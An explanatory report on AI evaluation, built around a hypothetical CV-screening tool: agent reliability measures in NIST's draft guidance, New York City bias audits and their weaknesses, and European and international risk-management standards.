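| Measure | Fails the same 20 tasks | Fails at random |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in five attempts | 80% | 99.97% |
| Success in all five attempts | 80% | 33% |

An employer can give the first agent's 20 difficult tasks to a person, but nobody knows which of the second agent's tasks to check. If developers report the best of several attempts, the second agent looks almost perfect.

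Researchers at Princeton urged NIST to make such differences part of its guide. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs and five attempts at each task. The study used twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources |
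| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with faults, changed environments and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success |
| Safety | How often it breaks set constraints, and how serious the harm is |

Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled technical faults well, such as a service that timed out, yet failed when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Most agents could not accurately predict which tasks they would get right.

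The Princeton researchers call these findings preliminary, and they used a limited set of benchmarks. The newest models in the study are also about a year old, so the results are weak evidence of current agents' reliability. The argument for measuring reliability separately doesn't depend on how reliable current agents are, because average accuracy can't distinguish the two agents in the example above.

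Their work also shows that a faulty benchmark can distort results. Some answer keys in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, were wrong, so an agent that was confident and right could appear overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks they had verified, predictability scores improved for almost all agents.

### Civil-society comments on the NIST draft

The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) came from the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations. The Alliance had used the draft guidance to test whether language models that recommend homes steer buyers by race. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when testers choose what to measure. A carefully run test can miss discrimination if nobody included it in the objectives.

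The groups asked NIST to add tests for discrimination, to support benchmarks for fields such as housing and employment, and to call for monitoring after launch. They also reported that manual checks found invented content and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed, and that the whole test could break if the company behind a grading model withdrew it.

Several of their proposals would "require" something, which doesn't suit a voluntary guide, though NIST could still adopt them as recommendations. The point about objectives seems right for the CV tool, because its provider could follow all nine practices without ever comparing results between groups of applicants.

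The Box Commons, a group that advocates independent credentials for AI agents, points out in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that the NIST draft doesn't explain how to apply its practices if a certificate depends on the result, or when to repeat a test after the model changes. A certifier would need a pass mark and rules on the tester's independence, neither of which matters much to a developer testing its own work.

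NIST said in advance that it did not plan to publish the comments. The final text will probably be the first clear sign of which ones it accepted.

### NIST's tests on withheld data and its TEVV-Athlon

NIST has also started running tests itself. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that their developers can't see. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. Data providers submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data and metrics. NIST plans to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty.

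The programme began with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes to expand to hundreds of tests over four phases but gives no dates. Participation is voluntary. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* reports that the agency warned against overinterpreting early results.

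Withholding the test data guards against contamination better than any rule about overlap with training data. It also prevents outsiders from finding wrong answer keys like those in τ-bench, so they have to trust NIST and the data provider to check the questions. A group of employers could offer NIST a set of CVs for a hiring test, though they would first have to address the applicants' privacy.

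In August 2026, NIST published another draft, AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), for organisations that want to design their own assessment, and took comments until 6 October. "TEVV" stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". The assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

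Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, lists four stages. An employer buying the CV tool might go through them like this:

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organise | Decide that the tool should save recruiters time without losing good applicants |
| Define and construct | Choose measures of both, and design a trial |
| Apply and measure | Have recruiters work with and without the tool |
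| Synthesise and interrogate | Ask whether the results would hold for other jobs, or once recruiters relied on the tool more |

An employer would learn more about its own hiring from such a trial than from a benchmark. But two employers who design different trials can't easily compare their results, and a provider can't base a general claim about its product on either result.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something. "SI" stands for super intelligence. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

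### International standards in preparation

None of these documents is an international standard. The closest equivalents are three further parts of the ISO/IEC 42119 series: Part 3 on verification and validation, Part 7 on red teaming, and Part 8 on the quality of generative systems that take a text prompt and return text. ISO and IEC were still drafting all three when they published Part 2 in November 2025.

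Part 8 should suit a CV tool that writes summaries. An agent that also sends invitations does more than return text, so its provider would need further tests for those actions.

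## Bias audits

A bias audit compares a system's results for different groups of people, such as men and women. The CV tool's recall of 80% is an average over all applicants, so recall could be far lower for women than for men. New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, uses a simple measure called the impact ratio.

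### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom a tool moves forward. If the CV tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 42%. The impact ratio divides a group's rate by the highest rate of any group, so for women it is 0.42 / 0.50, or 0.84.

Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, auditors in New York use the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call the median an unrealistic cut-off because employers choose their own. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above it, which gives an impact ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is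 0.43.

Under the four-fifths rule, a convention from US employment law, federal agencies have generally treated an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, which occurs when a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A selection method with a ratio of 0.75 can be lawful if the employer can justify it, and a ratio of 0.85 doesn't protect an employer whose process is illegal in some other way.

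Small samples also make the ratio imprecise. The usual approximate 95% interval for the example is

0.84 × e^(±1.96 × √(0.58/42 + 0.50/50))

or about 0.62 to 1.14. The same data are compatible with a serious disadvantage for women and with a slight advantage.

### Comparing error rates

Selection rates do not account for who was qualified. Auditors who know, or think they know, which applicants were qualified can instead compare error rates between groups. The table divides the 1,000 applicants from the earlier classifier test into 500 men and 500 women in two ways. In both cases, the tool recommends 160 qualified and 60 unqualified people, as before.

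| | Case A: men | Case A: women | Case B: men | Case B: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 100 | 100 | 130 | 70 |
| Qualified and recommended | 90 | 70 | 104 | 56 |
| Unqualified but recommended | 30 | 30 | 28 | 32 |
| Selection rate | 24% | 20% | 26.4% | 17.6% |
| Recall | 90% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Impact ratio | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.67 |

In Case A, the tool satisfies the four-fifths rule but misses 30% of the qualified women and only 10% of the qualified men. In Case B, it makes errors at almost the same rates for both sexes and still falls well short of four-fifths, because more of the men are qualified. If q is the share of a group that is qualified, then

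selection rate = recall × q + false positive rate × (1 − q)

If a tool has the same recall and false positive rate for two groups, but one group has a larger share of qualified people, the groups will have different selection rates unless the tool recommends unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones. An auditor therefore usually can't require equal selection rates as well as equal recall and false positive rates.

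Error rates depend on the labels, so they may be a less fair test than they seem. If the recruiters who labelled the CVs underrated women, Case B might only show that the tool has copied their judgement. The impact ratio avoids this problem because it doesn't use labels.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City law makes the employer or employment agency that uses an automated employment decision tool, rather than the company that built it, responsible for ensuring that the tool has had a bias audit. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers and agencies must also give the required notices before they can use such a tool in the city. The audit must be less than a year old, and the auditor must have no financial stake in the tool or the employer.

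New York City's AI hiring law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, lists three ways to meet that test: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached by other means. An employer that gives a CV tool's recommendation the same weight as a recruiter's opinion therefore falls outside the law, while a competitor that gives the same tool more weight than any other factor might need an audit.

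The auditor calculates selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law doesn't cover age or disability. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they must state how many people they excluded because their sex or race was unknown. They normally use records of real applicants, which several employers may pool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, they may use test data.

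The employer then posts a summary of the results in the employment section of its website and tells applicants that it uses the tool. Applicants can ask for a different process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example to accommodate a disability.

Local Law 144 doesn't require any particular impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though it might face a claim under discrimination law. The fines are for failing to audit, publish or notify, and run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

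### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the official ratios leave them out. Suppose that, besides the 100 men and 100 women in the first example, the CV tool assessed 40 people of unknown sex and recommended 10 of them. The published ratio would still be 0.84. The true ratio depends on who the 40 were:

| Who the 40 were | Men's rate | Women's rate | Impact ratio |
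|---|---|---|---|
| 10 recommended men, 30 rejected women | 60/110 | 42/130 | 0.59 for women |
| 20 men and 20 women, 5 of each recommended | 55/120 | 47/120 | 0.85 for women |
| 10 recommended women, 30 rejected men | 50/130 | 52/110 | 0.81 for men |

Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar limits for real audits. They assigned all x missing applicants to one group, left the other groups unchanged, and asked what would happen if the tool had selected none or all of them:

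selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

For women in the example, this gives a selection rate between 42/140 and 82/140. Dividing by the men's 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.60 and 1.17.

In 83% of the New York audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for well over half of them. Where the audits disclosed the number missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case, since the missing people won't all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The lower figure is probably the better guide, although people who withhold their race may well differ from those who give it.

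An auditor could narrow the limits by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. The law doesn't require this.

### How many employers publish audits

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports the first large count of employers' posted bias audits and notices to applicants. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, taking up to 30 minutes on each. After checks and a follow-up survey of the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had posted both. Most of the employers in the sample had hired recent Cornell University graduates, so the study provides little evidence about low-wage employers.

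These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit that outsiders could find may not use a hiring tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may have hidden the report in an obscure part of its website. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases like these, where outsiders can't tell whether an employer is violating the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

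Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, where each audit covers one tool used for one kind of job. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report they cite, but much of that software may be outside the law's scope.

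In the earlier study, nine of 386 impact ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8. In the later study, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The first figure is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits, so they don't necessarily conflict. The 13 distinct reports in the earlier study had about 30 ratios each, and if 2.3% of ratios were low at random, about half of all reports that size would contain a low one. All the low ratios in the later study came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

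Some audits had more basic faults. In at least one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, which has no racial bias and is unrelated to the tool. Another used test data that produced the same selection rate for every group. Because some auditors hadn't used the most selected group as the comparison, more than half the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition.

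### What auditors reported

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, many of them auditors, between July 2023 and January 2024. The interviews explain some of the problems in the published reports.

Auditors struggled to get data. The law applies to employers, but the company that sells the tool often holds the records and has no duty to release them. Interviewees said auditors often inferred applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names, although the city's rules prohibit this. One client had no data on sex and assumed a 50/50 split because the US population is roughly half women, so an auditor could not measure any difference between men and women.

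The rules also did not prevent cherry-picking. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily select rows from a client's data "that would give stellar results". The auditor denied ever doing so, but readers of a published audit would have no way to check whether the data had been selected this way.

Auditors also disagreed about independence. Some saw no conflict in auditing a client and also advising it on how to reduce bias. Others thought an auditor should only assess, as in financial auditing, where US law bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. A few employers had an internal department do the audit and called the result independent.

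Employers have a reason not to publish bad results, since a low ratio could help someone sue them. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also found that one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though they couldn't establish why. If employers often withhold bad results, the published audits will show higher ratios than audits as a whole.

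### Enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting.

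All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The comparison therefore shows that the city missed faults in published audits. It gives no information about employers that should have published an audit and didn't.

The city relied mainly on complaints, but when the state's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible, DLA Piper reports. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even with a working helpline, applicants would rarely know they had grounds to complain, because they can't see how much weight an employer gives to a tool.

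The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. It cited limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt expect more structured enforcement, though their firm sells bias audits and would benefit from it.

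The department has since become more assertive. *Don't Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division under Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decisions are among his priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the AI strategy he outlined in autumn 2026 emphasises enforcing existing laws. These changes affect the department's work as a whole. They make penalties under Local Law 144 more likely, but they don't show that the department has fined an employer for a missing or faulty audit.

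Federal policy has moved the other way. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on unintentional discrimination are unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). In the office's view, employers should be liable only for practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. By October, the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on the subject, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines of this kind, issued in 1978.

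Local Law 144 would remain in force after their withdrawal, because it never adopted the rule. But it takes its racial categories from a workforce report that large employers file with the EEOC, and Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports* describes a July 2026 vote to propose ending such reports, so the city may need to write its own list. Withdrawal would also reduce the risk that a low ratio leads to federal action. That would weaken the pressure on employers to fix a tool, but it might make them less afraid to publish their results.

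### What standards on bias add

ISO, IEC and IEEE have published three documents that cover much more than a ratio, and the European committee JTC 21 is drafting a fourth. They are written mainly for people who build or manage a system, whereas Local Law 144 applies to employers.

ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) describes where bias comes from and how to measure it. It defines bias as a systematic difference in treatment, which isn't necessarily unfair. The CV tool, for example, is supposed to treat nurses and plumbers differently when the vacancy is for a nurse. The report groups the sources of bias into human habits of thought, data and engineering decisions. A recruiter may favour applicants from a familiar university, the training data may contain few women, or a developer may include career gaps as an input. The report covers several measures, including demographic parity (equal selection rates),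 equality of opportunity (equal recall) and equalised odds (equal recall and equal false positive rates). Case B above nearly meets the last two but fails demographic parity.

ISO/IEC TS 12791, from 2024, gives methods for reducing unwanted bias in systems that classify things or predict quantities. They apply throughout a system's life, including when developers work out whom it will affect and which differences would be acceptable, choose data, and train and test the system. If the CV tool's training data contained few successful women, the developer could collect more examples or give the existing ones more weight.

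Providers need to check the law before using a technique for reducing bias. One common method sets a separate cut-off for each group, which could bring the impact ratio to 1, but US federal law forbids employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

IEEE 7003-2024 is a process standard centred on a "bias profile", a document in which an organisation records its decisions about bias over the system's life. The standard also covers how to choose validation data and how to state the limits within which a system has been validated. If a provider has tested its CV-screening tool only on applications for office jobs in the United States, a hospital in Spain should be able to learn this before buying the tool. Organisations also have to watch for drift, because a tool with balanced results at launch may become biased as the applicants or the jobs change.

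The European draft, prEN 18283, covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. It is meant to support the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act also lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, where this is necessary to detect and correct bias. That could ease the missing-data problem in Europe, although applicants would still have to be willing to provide this data.

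The three published documents set no general limit on the gap between groups. They also don't require a provider to publish its results, so an applicant may learn less from a provider that follows all three than from a single New York audit.

### The case for a simple published ratio

Much of the criticism of Local Law 144 concerns how employers collect and publish the ratios, not the ratio itself. Anyone with the counts can repeat the calculation without access to the model. Several auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed considered a mandatory, standard metric important, though one insisted that it must suit the purpose. Without a required metric, an auditor could try several and report the most flattering.

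Publication also lets outsiders check the auditors. Gerchick and colleagues could discover the random scores only because the audit was public. Some auditors saw wider benefits, such as clients starting to document their AI systems. One described the law as a flawed but necessary first step toward better ones.

Published figures can give false reassurance. One audit that relied entirely on test data displayed every result in green, for "clear". The law is meant to help applicants, but they may not understand the figures. Wright and colleagues found that none of the 13 distinct reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

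Better rules could fix much of this while keeping the ratio. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register of audits, permanent copies of old ones, results for applicants of unknown sex or race, and measures that reflect the cut-offs employers actually use. A register would be most effective against null compliance if employers had to file an audit, or a signed statement that their tool is out of scope, before using the tool.

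A legal minimum for the ratio is harder to defend. If a tool selected men and women with the same 50% probability, and 100 of each applied, chance alone would push the impact ratio below 0.8 more than one time in ten. The tool in Case B would fail at any sample size, and a minimum would give employers more reason to pick favourable data. A low ratio could instead trigger a duty to publish error rates for each group and explain the gap, which would help distinguish the tool in Case B from one that overlooks qualified women.

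## Risk assessment standards

Risk assessment standards explain how a provider should look for problems that a bias audit could miss, judge how serious they are and decide what to do about them. A bias audit measures differences between groups chosen in advance. New York's audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could reject everyone with a two-year gap in their CV without the audit showing a problem, unless the gaps also lowered the results for women.

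The main European text is the draft standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which JTC 21 released for enquiry in May 2026. It supports Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system, including hiring tools. The enquiry ran until the end of July, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives a later deadline of 11 November for comments on a German and English edition. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a sales page, lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date, and the text may change before then.

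### The vocabulary of product safety

JTC 21 based the draft on product safety and took many of its definitions from existing ISO and IEC guides. The table applies the main terms to one problem with the CV tool.

| Term | Meaning | CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The model treats a career break as a sign of a weak applicant |
| Hazardous situation | People are exposed to the hazard | A nurse who spent two years caring for a parent applies to a hospital that uses the tool |
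| Risk scenario | The events that lead to harm | The tool gives the nurse a low score, and no recruiter reads the CV |
| Harm | Damage to health, or interference with fundamental rights | The nurse loses an interview, possibly through unlawful discrimination |
| Risk | The combination of the harm's probability and severity | How often this happens, and how much it matters |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after controls | Rejections that still happen after the provider changes the tool |

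Separating these terms helps the provider see where it can intervene. It could retrain the model to remove the hazard, or keep the model unchanged and have a recruiter read every CV with a gap.

### Finding the hazards

The process starts with the intended purpose, meaning the use and conditions the provider describes in its instructions and sales material. If the provider promises in a brochure to "find the best people for any job", it can't later claim it built the tool only for office work.

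The provider also has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which can be deliberate or accidental and can involve other software. For example, the instructions might tell recruiters to read every CV, but the hospital might connect the tool to a program that emails a rejection to anyone with a low score. This misuse is easy to foresee, so the provider should plan for it.

The provider next identifies the hazards. It might find the career-break problem by checking its training data, where past recruiters often turned down people with gaps, or by hearing from a carers' organisation. The draft calls such organisations "proxies" when they represent people the system is likely to affect. Its definition of vulnerable groups covers people in temporary circumstances such as job loss and people who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood, so many applicants with career breaks would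 qualify.

### Estimating the risk and testing the tool

In the draft, the probability of harm includes people's exposure to the hazardous situation and their chance of avoiding the harm. For the CV tool, this gives

probability of harm = share exposed × share of those rejected × share of rejections that nobody corrects

The earlier classifier test included 200 qualified applicants, and the tool missed 40 of them. Suppose 20 of the 200 had a career break, and the tool missed eight of those 20. If recruiters later find a quarter of the missed applicants with career breaks, the probability that a qualified applicant has a career break and remains missed is 10% × 40% × 75%, or 3%. Among qualified applicants with a career break, the probability of remaining missed is 30%.

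Severity is harder to estimate, and the draft doesn't require a number for it. Losing one interview may be a minor harm, but if most hospitals in a region buy the same tool, the nurse could lose every interview for the same reason.

The provider then compares the risk with its risk acceptability criteria, which are its rules for deciding whether a risk is low enough. Suppose its limit is that adding a career break to a CV turns no more than 3% of recommendations into rejections. The provider can't tell from the eight missed applicants whether the tool meets this limit, because the tool might have missed some of them even without a career break on their CVs.

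A better test would take 400 CVs that the tool recommends, add a two-year career break to each and change nothing else. If the tool then rejects 60 of them, the rejection rate is 15%, five times the 3% limit. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds that they defined beforehand, so they can't raise the limit to 16% after seeing the result.

The draft also has a clause on testing in real-world conditions. The hospital might run the tool alongside its recruiters for a month without acting on the results. This could reveal problems that edited CVs don't, such as applicants who explain a break in a cover letter that the tool ignores. Participants may have to give informed consent.

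### Controls and the risk that remains

Article 9 puts controls in order, and the draft has its own clause on the hierarchy. Providers should first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. They then add protective measures for risks they can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For the career-break problem, the provider might take these steps:

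1. Remove employment dates from the model's inputs and retrain it.
2. Send any CV with a break to a recruiter instead of rejecting it automatically.
3. Warn employers about the problem and train their recruiters.

A warning comes last because it works only if recruiters read it and have time to act on it.

Suppose the provider removes the dates, repeats the test, and finds that the tool now rejects eight of the 400 CVs, or 2%. That meets the provider's limit of 3%, but a competitor with a limit of 1% would have to keep working on an identical tool. Both providers could satisfy the draft on this point, because it requires objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

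Controls can also create new hazards. Without dates, the model's output can't reflect how recent a nurse's training is, which may matter for patients' safety. The provider therefore has to reassess all the risks before accepting those that remain.

Small risks can also add up. If a tool has ten independent hazards and each causes it to reject 2% of good applicants, it will reject 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of them in total. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* criticises an older method for industrial accidents because it sets criteria for individual scenarios without explaining how to sum them. JTC 21 has included a separate process for setting criteria for the overall residual risk, so a provider that accepts 2% for each hazard will still have to decide whether it accepts 18%.

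After sale, the provider collects information about the tool in use, reviews it and acts on it. The provider could repeat the 400-CV test after every update and ask employers how often recruiters overrule the tool. The companion draft on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, links record-keeping to the hazards. If a harm is irreversible, the provider has to arrange for logs to last until someone can identify the harm and its cause. A rejected nurse might not suspect the tool until months later, after several more rejections.

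### Fundamental rights

Product safety standards traditionally deal with injuries, but JTC 21 added interference with fundamental rights to an existing definition of harm. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) points out that nobody had previously used harmonised standards or the CE mark, which manufacturers put on products that meet EU rules, to attest to compliance with fundamental rights.

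Many companies score risks by multiplying probability by severity. On scales of one to five, a rare but serious injury (1 × 4) gets the same score as a common but minor one (4 × 1), and a manufacturer could defend spending the same on each. This method works badly for rights. If a CV-screening tool can't read documents written with software for blind people, the score may be low because few applicants are affected, yet each of them has the same right to equal treatment as anyone else.

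Whether a practice violates a right can also depend on the reason for it. Under EU law, a neutral rule that puts women at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Rejecting 15% of applicants for their career breaks could therefore be lawful if the job calls for recent experience, while rejecting only 2% could be unlawful if the job doesn't.

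*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) argues that the main difficulties of regulating AI by risk arise because the risks concern fundamental rights and values. *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems* (Prinzie) notes that methods exist for deciding which health and safety risks are acceptable, but are lacking for the other risks the AI Act covers.

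Under the draft's definitions, an interference counts as harm even if the person suffers no loss and never learns of it, as with covert surveillance. The views of the people affected can be evidence of an interference but aren't conclusive. The draft also distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions. It would make little sense to set an acceptable rate of violations for an absolute right.

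An informative annex, which adds no requirements, gives guidance on setting acceptability criteria for interferences with rights. For the CV tool, a sensible criterion would follow the legal test, for example "the tool may consider a career break only if the employer can show that the job requires recent practice". The provider could use the 400-CV test to check whether career breaks affect the tool's results for jobs without that requirement.

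The director of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) writes in the agency's report *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025) that a fundamental rights approach to AI is feasible and supports the trust that innovation needs. According to ETUC, the report draws on interviews with experts and with providers and deployers in fields including employment. But a provider can assess risks to rights carefully and still not know how much residual risk is acceptable.

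### Risk to the organisation

ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which are normally the organisation's own. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* quotes the standard's definition of risk management as coordinated activities "to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk". ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) applies the same approach to AI. Both standards contain guidance rather than requirements.

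Suppose the provider estimates a 2% chance that the career-break problem will lead to a lawsuit costing €500,000, an expected loss of €10,000. If retraining the model costs €40,000, a provider that considers only its own finances would leave the model as it is. It might also buy insurance, which ISO 31000 lists among the ways to share a risk. Insurance would protect the provider but wouldn't change which applicants get interviews.

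JTC 21 states that prEN 18228 is not for managing risks that organisations face. ISO/IEC 23894 can still lead to the same decision as prEN 18228, because it lists fairness as a possible objective for AI, and an organisation may choose fair treatment of applicants as an objective. The difference between the standards matters most when a company can harm people at little cost to itself.

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system benefits and harms individuals, groups and society. A hospital assessing a CV-screening tool, for example, might record that it gives applicants faster replies but disadvantages carers. Unlike the European draft, the standard doesn't require anyone to reduce the harms to an acceptable level.

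The AI Act separately provides for fundamental rights impact assessments by public bodies and some other deployers. A public hospital would therefore generally need one for the CV tool, but most private employers would not. ETUC reports that the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published a guide to these assessments in December 2025. They recommend involving people the system may affect and being open with the public. CEN and CENELEC also have a project on the subject, which was at the pre-draft stage in October 2024, according to AI Standards Hub's *Impact assessment in the context of the EU Fundamental Rights*.

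NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary American document from 2023, covers harm to people, organisations and ecosystems. It groups the work into four functions:

| Function | Purpose | Example for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies, roles and a culture of attention to risk | Name the manager who answers for unfair rejections |
| Map | Understand the context and identify risks | Find out who takes career breaks and which employers will use the tool |
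| Measure | Analyse and track the risks | Run the 400-CV test |
| Manage | Set priorities and respond | Retrain the model, or stop selling it |

The Govern function applies throughout the other three. Organisations can choose which parts of the framework to use, which makes it easier to adapt than the European draft but harder to audit. NIST leaves risk tolerance to the organisation, so its framework would not settle whether 1% or 3% was acceptable either.

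### Agreement between assessors

If two competent assessors give the same tool very different ratings, a provider can seek out the more favorable one. Research on other hazards suggests this could be a serious problem. *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (Ball and Watt, 2013) examined ratings of hazards in public leisure activities and travel. It found that different assessors may rate the same hazard very differently, and that the ratings remained widely scattered even after lengthy reflection.

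Their study didn't concern AI, but the CV tool leaves similar room for disagreement. An assessor who considers all qualified applicants would put the probability of harm at 3% and might call it "unlikely". Another who considers only those with career breaks would get 30% from the same data and might call it "likely". A standard could reduce this problem by requiring assessors to state which group each probability applies to.

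New kinds of models add uncertainty because nobody has a long record of their failures. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require analysis of known types of failure, such as a change in the data a system receives. Where nobody knows the right threshold, they suggest releasing the system in stages and watching for early signs of harm. The provider of the CV tool could begin with one hospital, which would limit the damage from a wrong estimate.

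Regulators could also measure agreement directly by giving several assessors the same risk management file (the provider's records of its risk work) and calculating Cohen's kappa for their ratings. ISO/IEC suggest the same check for people who label test data. If agreement were low, regulators would have reason to distrust any single rating, including the provider's own.

### Whether providers should set their own limits

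The European draft's sentence on risk levels is almost identical to one in ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. Under that standard, manufacturers of heart valves and thermometers have long set their own criteria for acceptable risk. They know their products better than a committee does, and no single limit would suit both products.

The comparison with medical devices is weaker for hiring tools. A patient who takes the risk of a heart valve also gets the benefit, whereas a CV tool saves employers time and puts the risk on applicants. Independent bodies also check the riskier medical devices before sale, while providers of hiring tools normally assess their own products under the AI Act.

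Civil-society groups object to delegating such decisions at all. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in *The role of standards and standardisation processes in the EU's Artificial Intelligence* that harmonised standards must not take decisions that require a democratic process. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the European consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC call the line between what legislators must decide and what they can delegate to standards bodies "blurred". JTC 21 has avoided deciding the acceptable level of risk itself, but this leaves the decision to companies, which have even less of a democratic mandate.

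Some legal scholars would instead give providers clearer principles. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a proposal to judge risks by reasonableness, as courts do in negligence cases. Developers could consider whether a safety measure is worth its cost and whether it reduces the system's benefits. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects acceptable risk to the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) lists the lack of a risk-benefit analysis among the AI Act's weaknesses.

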